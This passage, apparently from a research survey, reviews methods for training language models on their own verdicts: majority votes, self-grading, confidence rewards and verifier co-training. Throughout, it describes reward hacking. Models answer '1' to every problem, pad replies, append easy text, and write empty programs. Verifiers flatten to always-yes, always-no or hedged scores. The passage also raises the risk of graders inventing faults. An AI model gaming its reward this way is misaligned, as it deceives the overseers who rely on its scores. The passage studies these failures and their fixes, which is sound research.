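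| Those that pass all four checks | 52% | 80.5% | 84.2% | 86.7% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 91.0% |

VSI discarded about a third of the solutions with correct answers. After one round it was slightly behind the answer-only filter, but it continued to improve after the filter had levelled off. On 500 MATH problems that were not part of the training, VSI raised accuracy from 45.5% to 51.2%, compared with 46.2% for the answer-only filter. A further version, which also trained the model to prefer solutions that passed all the checks over those with only a correct answer, finished at 91.2% on GSM8K.

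Zhang attributes the difference to the removal of lucky guesses, but the filter also favours solutions with tidy, explicit arithmetic and reduces the size of the training set, and either effect could also explain the difference. No run discarded a random third of the correct-answer solutions, which would have tested whether the checks mattered. Solutions were limited to 1,536 tokens in training and 2,048 in the test, so part of every gain may come from learning to finish within the limit. Correct-answer solutions also passed the checks more often in later rounds, but training had selected for solutions that passed them.

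If the explanation is right, it supports the weak form of the thesis, since a better verifier let the same model improve further. The extra checks are still an outside signal, because a program does the arithmetic and a person wrote the rules. Mang and colleagues had the same aim, but used a trained judge that scores the reasoning against a marking scheme for each problem. Training on the judge's scores cut miracle steps by 71%, but the marking schemes and the scores used to train the judge came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model.

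The third row of Zhang's table gives the results for majority voting, which uses no answer key. It scored within a point of the answer-only filter and did slightly better on the MATH problems, with 48.0%. So in this experiment, the key gave almost no advantage over majority voting. One reason is that Qwen3-4B-Thinking already solved about 80% of the problems, so its most common answer was usually right. For GPT-J, which solved 3% of GSM8K before training, the most common answer would usually have been wrong.

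## Training experiments in which the model is its own judge

Zhang's majority-vote run used no answer key. Other researchers have also trained models without one, judging each model's answers only by votes, its own grades or its confidence.

### One round of majority voting

Wang and colleagues had suggested using majority votes to produce training data. Huang, Gu and colleagues did this with PaLM-540B in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022). They gave the model questions from several training sets without the answers, had it write 32 solutions to each question, and fine-tuned it on every solution that reached the most common answer.

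On GSM8K, accuracy with a single answer rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, close to the 74.4% that the model had reached by voting before training. Voting with the trained model reached 82.1%, so the training did more than teach the model to produce its earlier voted answers in one attempt. The model also improved on tasks outside its training, for example from 35.8% to 39.0% on a set of algebra questions.

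The method worked because an answer was more often right when more of the 32 solutions shared it. When the most common answer was wrong, fewer solutions tended to share it, so it contributed fewer training examples. People did write the worked examples in the prompts, and the loop ran for only one round.

### A model that grades its own replies

Voting is no use for open-ended requests such as "explain this poem". Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model grade its replies instead. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 replies written by people and 1,630 examples of grading. Each round then went as follows:

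1. A separate, fixed model writes new requests in the style of the human ones.
2. The model in training writes four replies to each request.
3. The same model grades each reply out of five, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the grades are averaged.
4. The best and worst replies form a pair, and DPO trains the model to prefer the better one.

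The table shows the model's results over two such rounds. Win rate is how often GPT-4 judged the model's reply better than GPT-4 Turbo's. Judging accuracy is how often the model ranked two replies in the same order as people did.

| Version | Win rate | Average length of replies (first version = 1) | Judging accuracy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the human examples | 9.9% | 1.0 | 78.7% | 60.3% |
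| After one self-graded round | 15.4% | 1.4 | 80.4% | 59.3% |
| After two self-graded rounds | 20.4% | 2.3 | 81.7% | 57.7% |

The win rate doubled, but the replies also became more than twice as long, and language models that act as judges tend to favour long replies. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed. In a blind comparison on 50 requests, human judges also preferred the later versions by a growing margin, but these judges were the researchers themselves, and people may favour longer replies too. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from better content. Accuracy fell slightly on GSM8K, where longer answers do not score higher.

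Judging improved over the two self-graded rounds even though they contained no grading examples, but only by three points. The human-based grading examples had already raised judging accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7%. The wording of the grading instructions mattered far more. With a different five-point scale, the model without grading examples agreed with people on only 26.6% of pairs, compared with 65.1%. Another company's model, Claude 2, also helped decide when to stop each round of training, so the process did not rely only on the model's own judgments.

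The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, a successor to self-rewarding that also trains the judge, because a judge that does not improve eventually stops giving useful feedback. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for repeated self-rewarding, but the reward it studies is the log-probability that the current model assigns to a response. The guarantees therefore apply to a form of repeated sharpening, not to a model that writes out grades.

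### Majority votes as a continuing reward

Huang, Gu and colleagues took one vote and trained on the result. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) makes the vote part of reinforcement learning, in a method called Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). At each step, the current model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. A solution earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the most common answer to its problem and 0 otherwise. Training on these rewards updates the model, which then writes the solutions for the next vote.

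Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained separately on three sets of problems and tested on recent competition problems that were in none of them. When the training problems came from MATH or past AIME exams, SRT did about as well as training with the true answers. At its best, SRT roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy.

The third set, DAPO, has about 17,400 problems and is harder. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did in training with true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly 75% of the level that training eventually reached, and then collapsed. By step 1,200, the model responded to every problem with a few incoherent fragments and the final answer 1. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. The 7B model collapsed on MATH too when training went beyond two passes through the problems.

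This was not a failure of optimisation. Suppose a model gives answer a to problem x with probability p(a | x). With many samples, the most common answer is the one with the highest probability, so the expected reward is

R(x) = max over a of p(a | x).

The reward in this formula reaches its maximum of 1 whenever all the samples agree, whether or not they are correct. A model could earn this maximum by solving every problem, but always answering "1" would also earn it and is much easier to learn.

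On a single problem, the vote would usually just favor an answer that was already common. With a large training set, the model keeps encountering new problems on which its samples disagree, so training also rewards any behavior that makes them agree on every problem, such as always answering 1. The training included a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but it was too weak to prevent this.

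The collapse also shows that the strong form of the thesis can be too optimistic. Once the model's verdicts were no longer informative, further training destroyed its earlier gains rather than merely failing to add to them, while the reward kept rising.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, with true answers, and stopped when accuracy on these peaked. The peak came at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small set was enough. It is still an outside signal, though it never enters the reward.
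- **Fixing the votes.** They took all the votes from the starting model before training began. Always answering 1 then earns almost nothing. Training was stable and did about as well as SRT at its best, which suggests that updating the votes had added little.
- **Using easier problems.** They kept the third of DAPO on which the starting model's samples agreed most, which requires no true answers. The model did not collapse in three passes through these problems, and it did about as well as a model trained with true answers on all of DAPO. The reward soon levelled off at around 0.9, so little pressure remained to cheat. They warn that longer training could still cause a collapse.

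### Voting on the test questions themselves

Since voting needs no reference answers, a model can also train on the questions it will be tested on. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with essentially the same reward as SRT. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on 500 MATH problems, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on graduate-level science questions.

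The trained models also beat the starting models' majority votes. On one set of competition problems, a 1.5B model's average single-answer accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of its original majority vote over 16 samples. If training had only taught the model to give its original majority answer to each question, the two accuracies would have been equal. Practice on some questions must therefore have helped with others.

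Some of that help probably had little to do with mathematics, and the model may largely have learned to finish its answer and stop. Before training, the 1.5B model solved 26% of the easiest MATH problems but 36% of the medium ones, which would be odd if difficulty were holding it back. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged about 2,300 tokens (words or word fragments), with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged about 620 tokens, and it solved 71% of them.

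Zuo and colleagues also ask how TTRL can work on AIME, where the first votes picked the right answer for only 37% of problems. They point out that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. When wrong answers are scattered, most of them differ from the winning answer and so correctly receive no reward, even if the winning answer is also wrong.

This figure can be high even when the vote rewards only wrong solutions. Suppose that 3 of 100 solutions are correct, 17 share one wrong answer, and the other 80 have different wrong answers. The vote rewards the 17 and treats the 3 correct solutions the same as the other 80. The reward is correct for 80 of the 100 solutions, but the gap in the covariance formula is negative. The useful signal must have come mainly from the 37% of problems where the vote was right.

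Unlike SRT trained on DAPO, TTRL did not collapse. Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability when they trained on AIME 2024, and they suggest that the small number of questions explains it. Once the model consistently gives the same answer to each of the 30 questions, its samples for a question all earn the same reward and training no longer changes the model.

The method's success depends on what the model can already do. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) tested TTRL on three kinds of task. Qwen2.5-7B gained 21 and 28 points on two of them, but on the third it rose only from 1.5% to 1.8%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started that task at 0.8% and stayed there. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that on some competition problems, the first vote was correct but the model lost the correct answer during training. The paper attributes this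 to repeated reinforcement of wrong majorities.

### Rewarding confidence

A model's confidence can serve as a reward even when there is no final answer to compare. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor, which uses a measure known as self-certainty. At each position in a response, the model gives a probability p_j to each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. Self-certainty at that position is

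−(1/V) · Σ log(V · p_j),

summed over the vocabulary, and the reward is its average over the response. It is zero when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the model rules tokens out.

RENT and EM-RL, two other methods from 2025, reward low entropy, where entropy is −Σ p_j log p_j. Entropy and self-certainty can rank models' confidence differently. For example, with a vocabulary of four tokens, one model might give the first token 97% and the others 1% each, while another gives two tokens 0.005% each and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The first model is more confident by entropy (0.17 against 0.69), but the second is more confident by self-certainty (3.9 against 2.1) because it gives two tokens much lower probabilities. Low entropy therefore means favoring one continuation, while self-certainty can be high even when a few remain likely.

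Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH problems with three different rewards. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and CRUXEval asks what a given program will output.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Match with the true answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Match with the most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
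| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding confidence worked slightly less well than rewarding correct answers in mathematics, but better on the two programming tests. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the confidence reward applies to the whole response, not only the final answer. Again, part of the gain was probably in presentation. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but it initially wrote repetitive nonsense in response to chat-style prompts. Some models have improved even when rewards were random, which makes gains like these harder to interpret.

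When the starting model scored confidence throughout training, the generator learned after about 100 steps to add an extra, already solved problem to the end of its response. This raised its average confidence, but its accuracy collapsed. The behavior did not appear when the scorer was updated along with the generator.

Shafayat and colleagues found the opposite: fixing the votes made their training more stable. This is probably because a fixed vote sets one target answer per problem, and adding text doesn't help the generator match it. A fixed confidence scorer assigns a score to any text, so the generator can search for text that scores well. Updating the scorer doesn't guarantee stable training either, since a reward for low entropy led to collapse in the same setting.

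The methods differ in what they treat as evidence that a response is good, and so in how a model can raise its reward without improving:

| Method | Evidence of quality | A way to raise the reward without improving |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | The model's own grade out of five | Write longer replies, if the grader favours them |
| SRT and TTRL | Agreement with the most common answer | Give every problem the same answer |
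| Intuitor | Many tokens ruled out at each position | Add text that the model finds easy |
| RENT and EM-RL | Probability concentrated on few tokens | Write predictable text, such as repetition |

### Closed loops against true answers

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (June 2026), Qi, Baby and colleagues measured how much a model loses by relying on its own verdicts. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out from their statements which type each person is. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

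The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. Solutions it usually called correct were paired with ones it usually called incorrect, and the model was trained on the pairs with DPO. In a variant, the model criticised and revised its solutions, and each pair consisted of a rejected solution and its accepted revision. The training puzzles involved two or three people, while the test puzzles involved up to eight.

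| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts with revision | True verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The column for own verdicts shows results from the best of four settings for how consistent the verdicts had to be. The other three settings made the 1B model worse. With revision, the 12B model did nearly as well when trained on its own verdicts as when trained on true ones.

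Qi and colleagues conclude that a model needs around 30% accuracy on these puzzles before its verdicts are worth training on. A check of 100 solutions, half of them correct, fits this. The 4B model accepted 52% of the correct solutions and 42% of the wrong ones, while the 1B model accepted 32% and 30%, hardly better than chance. But three sizes of one model family are too few to locate a threshold precisely. Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 17% accuracy, gained two points from training on its own verdicts and 13 from training on true ones.

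The 4B model's verdicts were also weak, but its accuracy on two- and three-person puzzles rose by nine points. By the one-round formula, a single verdict of that quality would raise accuracy by about five points if the model simply imitated the accepted solutions. Combining 16 verdicts probably helped, and DPO also trains the model away from rejected solutions, which can improve it more than imitation would. The five-point estimate is rough because the check covered only 100 solutions.

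Qi and colleagues report a persistent shortfall of 8 to 13 points for the 4B model. This compares every self-judged method with the best result from true verdicts, 53.3%, which took two stages of training. After one stage each, the shortfall was 5.9 points. Their two-stage runs show more clearly where true verdicts matter:

| Verdicts on puzzles with 2–3 people | Verdicts on puzzles with 4–5 people | Final accuracy |
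|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 44.8% |
| True | Own | 48.0% |
| Own | True | 53.3% |
| True | True | 53.3% |

When the second stage used true verdicts, the model did equally well whether the first stage had used true verdicts or the model's own. Its own verdicts were good enough for the easy puzzles, but true verdicts helped on the harder ones. Self-judged training also did little to widen the range of puzzles the model could solve at all. After three rounds on the easy puzzles, pass@1 had risen from 31.0% to 44.1%, but pass@32 only from 78.0% to 78.8%.

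Other experiments, including Zhang's majority-vote run on GSM8K and SRT on MATH, found almost no shortfall. These results are compatible with those of Qi and colleagues if the size of the shortfall depends on how often the model judges correctly on the problems it trains on. Zhang's model started at about 80% on GSM8K, whereas the 4B Gemma model solved 31% of the four- and five-person puzzles.

However, accurate verdicts do not guarantee a large gain. Qi and colleagues also trained the 4B model on 20,000 general reasoning questions, many of which have no answer that a program could check. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose only from 75.8% to 77.4%, although in a separate test its verdicts on MATH solutions were right more than 80% of the time. The researchers suspect that its verdicts were less reliable on the open-ended training questions, but could not confirm this without true answers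 to those questions.

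## Training experiments that improve the verifier along with the generator

Training a generator changes the errors it makes. In the earlier example of a verifier with a blind spot, errors the verifier couldn't detect made up nearly all the mistakes left after three rounds, and accuracy stalled at about 67%. A verifier trained only on the starting model's outputs has the same problem, because its training data contained few of the errors that dominate later.

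Co-training keeps updating the verifier on the generator's current outputs. In the same example, suppose someone labels a batch of outputs after the third round, and training on these labels reduces the share of hidden errors the verifier accepts from 80% to 40%. The next round of selection then raises accuracy from 67% to 80%. The gap has reopened, but only because the labels provided information the verifier lacked, so the benefit of co-training depends heavily on the source of the labels.

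Two experiments show verifiers falling behind as generators improve. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) froze a verifier while continuing to train the generator, and the verifier's verdicts became less accurate. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model both to write programs and to compare pairs of programs, with test runs as the outside signal. The pairs came from the model's current outputs in one version of the experiment, and all came from the model before this training in the other. When each trained model chose among its own attempts, the one trained on current outputs was more accurate on all three programming benchmarks, though this measure combines the quality of the generator with that of the verifier.

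### Two early designs

STaR and ReST-EM discard wrong solutions, but *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses them to train a verifier. In each of three rounds, a Llama 2 or Code Llama model writes 16 solutions to every problem, and an answer key or a set of tests determines which are correct. The generator trains on the correct solutions, while the verifier trains with DPO on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. The trained verifier scores a solution by the probability it assigns to that solution.

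At test time, when there is no answer key, the verifier picks the best of 64 solutions. Accuracy was 6 to 17 points higher than with earlier methods in mathematics and 4 to 12 points higher in programming. The margins over STaR overstate the verifier's benefit, because STaR had only one attempt per problem. In a fairer comparison, with the same number of samples, three rounds of 16 solutions per problem did better than a single round of 48, so solutions from improved generators seem to have made better training material for the verifier. A fourth round added only 0.3 points in programming.

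Hosseini and colleagues also tried using the verifier during training, to choose among solutions that had already passed the tests. This brought no substantial gain on the one task they tried, where the tests had already done most of the selecting. The verifier became worse at solving problems within about 2,000 training updates, while it became much better at picking good solutions.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trains a model to grade replies better by having it compare its own judgements. The method extends self-rewarding, in which a model grades its own replies. After some initial training on replies ranked by people, Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes seven replies to each request and grades each one 11 times. For the reply whose grades vary most, it compares its written judgements in pairs and picks the one it thinks applies the marking scheme more accurately. DPO then trains the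 model to prefer the winning judgement as well as the better reply. To keep replies from getting longer, the method chooses the shortest of those with similarly high grades as the better reply.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's replies to GPT-4 Turbo's, after a correction for length. Both methods used length control, but only meta-rewarding trained the judge, and it did so only in the first two rounds.

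| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The final advantage of 3.9 points is less impressive given that it was 0.6 points in the previous round. Training the judge on its own assessments of its judgements mostly made it more generous. At first, the model preferred the judgement with the higher grade in 63% of its comparisons, but after one round of training it did so in 98%. The average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good replies from better ones. On pairs that GPT-4 had ranked, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 57% of the time, compared with 56% for the original Llama model.

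### Grading proofs and checking the criticisms

Answer keys are of little use for proofs, because the reasoning itself has to be checked. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) set out to train a model that could judge proofs without a reference solution, and to "maintain the generation-verification gap" as the model got better at writing proofs. They built the system in four steps.

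1. Train a grader. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs for problems from a collection of 17,503, and mathematicians graded a sample of them 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The grader lists a proof's faults and predicts its grade. Its reward is 1 minus the distance between its grade and the expert's.
2. Train a second grader to check the criticisms. The first grader could earn full reward by giving a bad proof a low grade while inventing the faults. Mathematicians therefore also marked the quality of its criticisms, and a second grader, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these marks. Multiplying the first grader's reward by the meta-verifier's mark raised the average quality of its criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, as judged by the meta-verifier, with no loss of accuracy in the grades.
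3. Train the generator to assess itself. A generator that had to write a proof and evaluate it in one go tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate grader easily found faults. So part of its reward now depends on the honesty of its evaluation.
4. Label new proofs automatically. As the generator improves, its errors get subtler and human grading gets slower. The grader reads each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every reading that reports a fault. If enough readings with the lowest grade survive this check, the proof gets that grade. If no reported fault survives, it gets a 1. Doubtful cases go to experts or into the bin.

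In the third step, let s be the grader's verdict on the proof, s′ the generator's own verdict and m the meta-verifier's mark for the self-criticism. Leaving out a requirement on format, the reward is

R = 0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·m.

With m = 1 throughout, the possible rewards are as follows.

| Grade of the proof | Generator says 0 | Generator says 0.5 | Generator says 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
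| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Admitting a fault pays better than bluffing, and repairing it before handing in the proof pays better still.

The fourth step uses extra computation to produce labels. If the grader has a 5% chance of spotting a subtle error in one reading, it has a 96% chance of spotting it at least once in 64 independent readings. Training on the resulting label teaches the grader to find in one reading what used to take dozens. This is the same method as training a generator on its majority answers, applied to verdicts instead of solutions. It works only if confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, which is a second gap. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that they agreed well with expert judgement. But if the grader never notices an error, the solution containing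 it gets a grade of 1, and the next grader learns to accept that error.

For the hardest competition problems, the final model kept a pool of 64 proofs, read each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians marked the proof that the model rated highest. The model solved five of the six problems in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of the six in the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad with part of a fifth. Both were gold-medal scores. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The results show that a trained grader can guide a search for proofs. They are weaker evidence for co-training, because a strong starting model and a very large search also contributed.

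*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) credits loops of writing, checking and revising with AI breakthroughs in frontier mathematics as well as on competition problems.

### A verifier that learns from a better-informed copy of itself

Wu and Raghunathan wanted to train a model to criticise solutions usefully without needing mathematicians to mark the criticism. Checking the final answer can show that a solution is wrong, but not where. A model that cannot find the flaw alone can often find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution. Their method, self-trained verification (STV), uses two copies of one model. The teacher sees the problem, the attempt and a reference solution, while the student sees only the problem and the attempt, as it will at test time. The student writes a verdict and a criticism, and training moves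 its probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's. A second reward, for correctly judging whether the answer is right, keeps the verdicts accurate.

The generator writes a solution, and the verifier either accepts it or returns criticism that the generator uses to revise, for up to 20 rounds. The main tests used Qwen3-8B in both roles on mathematics problems from DAPO and on science questions. Wu and Raghunathan sorted the problems by how well Qwen3-8B did without help. It solved "hard" problems in fewer than a fifth of its attempts and never solved the "hardest" ones. The table gives final accuracy and includes a model four times as large for comparison.

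| Problems | Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | Qwen3-8B, STV verifier | Qwen3-32B, no verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, hard | 20.6% | 27.4% | 17.8% |
| Mathematics, hardest | about 3% | 5.5% | 2.7% |
| Science, hard | 11.4% | 42.4% | 25.1% |
| Science, hardest | 2.1% | 21.0% | 8.9% |

In science, the untrained verifier was practically useless, since the generator alone scored 11.5% and 1.5%. In mathematics, the relative gain was largest on the hardest problems, but accuracy on them stayed low.

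Simpler ways of training the verifier helped much less. Rewarding only correct verdicts helped slightly, and fine-tuning the student on the teacher's criticisms did not help at all. A version of DeepSeek's meta-verifier did not help either, but Wu and Raghunathan had to use GPT-5.2 in its place, so this result is weak evidence about the original. With the untrained verifier, scores rose from round to round but accuracy did not. To isolate the effect of criticism, Wu and Raghunathan also ran the loop with perfect verdicts. Adding the untrained model's criticism to these verdicts raised accuracy on the hard mathematics problems by 5.2 points, and STV's criticism raised it by a further 3.2 points.

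They then trained the generator inside this loop, which they call verifier-in-the-loop training. They started with a generator already trained with RLVR on the same training problems until it stopped improving. The generator wrote an attempt, received criticism from the frozen STV verifier and revised its answer. As before, the reward was whether the final answer matched the key. Accuracy on the *first* attempt, with no verifier at test time, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same number of extra steps of ordinary RLVR gave no gain.

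One variation removed the reference solutions. The generator criticised its own attempts, with no trained verifier, and only the reward used the answer key. In another, the generator saw the first half of a reference solution during training and had to continue it. These are the results over both sets of mathematics problems:

| Training after RLVR had converged | First attempt | After 20 rounds of revision |
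|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Continuing reference solutions | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| In the loop, with its own criticism | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| In the loop, with STV's criticism | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Without the trained verifier, the gain on the first attempt fell from 7.5 points to 6.1. Most of that gain therefore came from practice at revising. The better verifier mattered more over many rounds of revision.

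The same answer key could still be used to improve the model after RLVR had plateaued, probably because RLVR gets no signal from a problem when every attempt fails. If a revised attempt sometimes succeeds, the problem provides a signal again. On this account, the verifier helped the generator produce more correct answers, which were still identified using the answer key. Wu and Raghunathan ran only one cycle, training the verifier first and then freezing it. They suggest that a stronger generator could supply harder attempts for the next verifier, but the experiment does not show how many cycles would keep helping.

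### Labels, tests and votes

Other designs train the two roles together, often in one network. *RL Tango* (2025) alternates between training a generator and a separate verifier that comments on every step of a solution. The generator receives a reward for a correct final answer and a smaller one for each step that the verifier approves. The verifier receives a reward when its overall verdict matches the answer key, so nobody has to label steps. Average accuracy on five sets of competition problems was 25.5% higher, in relative terms, than with rewards for final answers alone. The verifier's step verdicts also improved, although its reward did not require them to be correct, and it outperformed other models of its size on a test of finding faulty steps.

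V1 trains one model both to write programs and to score them in pairs, and it uses test runs to check whether the scores are right. In training, the model produced four programs and four comparisons for each problem. Its first attempts were still better than those of a model trained by writing eight programs per problem, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests.

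*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to follow instructions with several requirements, such as a length limit and a list of forbidden words. A separate model, DeepSeek-R1, turns each instruction into a checklist. The model in training writes replies, then answers yes or no to each item, and the share of yeses is its reward. Unlike the other designs with labels, this one never uses an outside check to reward the generator. The model learns from labelled examples only as a verifier, and in that role it also trains on its own most confident verdicts on its recent replies.

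Two more methods use no labels and build on TTRL's majority-vote reward. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has a model take a vote over 32 solutions and then check up to eight of those that reached the winning answer. If the model judges most of these incorrect, the method drops the problem from that round. The verifier trains on the same votes, treating the winning answer as correct and the rarest answer as incorrect.

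A verifier trained on majority votes can learn to catch wrong majority answers if sound reasoning looks alike across problems, because what it learns where the majority is right then carries over to problems where the majority is wrong. During training of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier caught rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it rejected only about 5% of correct ones. If 70% of majority answers are right, filtering them at these rates would leave a set that is about 74% right with the initial catch rate and 82% right with the later one.

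Li and colleagues found that the verifier was more accurate than majority voting mainly when few solutions agreed and the vote was close to a guess. Its largest gain there was more than five points. When agreement was moderate or strong, it was no more accurate than the vote. Their method, TTRL-CoCoV, therefore trains the verifier on votes with strong agreement, uses the verifier to choose among the leading answers when agreement is weak, and skips verification when agreement is moderate. If the verifier rejects every candidate, the model learns nothing from that problem. A bonus for correct solutions of unusual length keeps the generator from writing every solution to the same template.

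| Method | What trains the verifier | What rewards the generator, or selects its examples |
|---|---|---|
| V-STaR | Answer key or tests | Answer key or tests |
| RL Tango | Answer key | Answer key, plus the verifier's view of each step |
| V1 | Tests | Tests |
| STV with in-the-loop training | Reference solutions and answer key | Answer key |
| Soft-SVeRL | Labelled examples and its own confident verdicts | Its own verdicts |
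| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Expert grades, then its own repeated readings | The grader's verdict |
| Meta-Rewarding | Its own comparisons of its judgements | Its own grades |
| CoVerRL | Majority votes | Majority votes that pass verification |
| TTRL-CoCoV | Majority votes and, where agreement is weak, its own choice | The same |

### How co-training fails

A verifier can sometimes earn its training reward more easily through a shortcut than by judging well. In *RL Tango*, the early generator got most problems wrong, so a verifier could score well by calling every solution incorrect, and it quickly learned to do so. To correct this, *RL Tango* weights each correct or incorrect solution in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of solutions of that kind, so the rarer kind counts more. With 90 wrong solutions and 10 right ones, each right one counts three times as much as a wrong one,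 which raises the right solutions' share of the total weight from 10% to 25%.

Pan and colleagues saw the same collapse when they combined majority votes with an existing method for training a model to check and revise. The verifier came to reject nearly everything, and the generator's accuracy collapsed too. CoVerRL stayed stable when it showed the verifier equal numbers of answers that had won and lost the vote. It also used a different training algorithm, so the balance may not fully explain the stability.

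The opposite failure appears when the verifier's verdicts are themselves the reward. Any update that makes the shared network output "yes" more often then raises the reward, even if the replies have not improved. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse. Without safeguards, their model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They combined four remedies. Labelled examples fix what counts as satisfying a requirement, and confident verdicts on recent replies keep the verifier up to date with the generator. A penalty makes "yes" less likely on selected checklist items from replies that did not pass in full, and taking several votes on each item reduces noise. A weaker penalty worked better than a strong one, which also suppressed correct "yes" verdicts. With all four remedies, the score rose to 77.0% after 100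 steps.

Singh, Li and colleagues describe two subtler failures in V1. In one, the verifier learns to hedge instead of distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones. Let v be the verifier's score for a program, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let y be 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the reward is 1 − |v − y|, a verifier that always answers 0.5 receives 0.5 every time, which is as much as confident guessing receives on average when half the programs are correct. The remedy is to reward only scores within 0.2 of y, so that an answer of 0.5 receives nothing.

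In the other failure, the generator began to produce empty programs. An empty program is obviously wrong, so the verifier easily judges it correctly and receives the full reward. Because one network plays both roles and training adds their rewards together, the network can get more reward by making the verifier's task trivial than by solving the problem. Singh, Li and colleagues stopped this by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program. If the generator writes only empty programs, the verifier then gets no reward.

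Both of V1's remedies rely on tests that determine which programs are correct. A developer who has only the model's votes can balance the examples, but cannot be sure that the "correct" labels are accurate.

### Whether the gap renews itself

In most of these experiments, the new information comes from outside the models. V-STaR, RL Tango and V1 label every new batch of outputs with an answer key or tests, which keeps the verifier current. Co-training adds a way to spread a right-or-wrong label over the steps of a solution, or to extend it to test problems that have no key. STV also uses reference solutions, which contain far more than a final answer. The success of these experiments supports the weak form of the thesis but does not test the strong form.

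Soft-SVeRL suggests how much an independent verifier helps. The model gained about three points on IFEval when trained on its own verdicts with all the safeguards. With the larger of two separate OpenAI models as the verifier, it gained about ten points in 200 steps and 11 in 500. The comparison is rough because the self-judged runs lasted only 100 steps. When Dash and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model as the verifier, the model gained nothing in 200 steps. The three-point gain was therefore probably due in good part to the labelled examples, although the self-judged runs also took more votes on each item.

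CoVerRL is the best evidence that a model can renew its own generation–verification gap. It uses training problems without answers. Pan and colleagues ran it once with the verifier's training switched off. Averaged over their four benchmarks, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's first-attempt accuracy was 33.4% with the verifier untrained, close to TTRL's 33.1%, and 36.9% with co-training. This gain is consistent with the limit on information, since votes and verdicts together can bring out knowledge that neither brings out alone. It is also consistent with the strong form of the thesis, but a gap measured before training would have underestimated what the model could gain, because its verification accuracy on one set of MATH problems rose from 56% to 81% during training.

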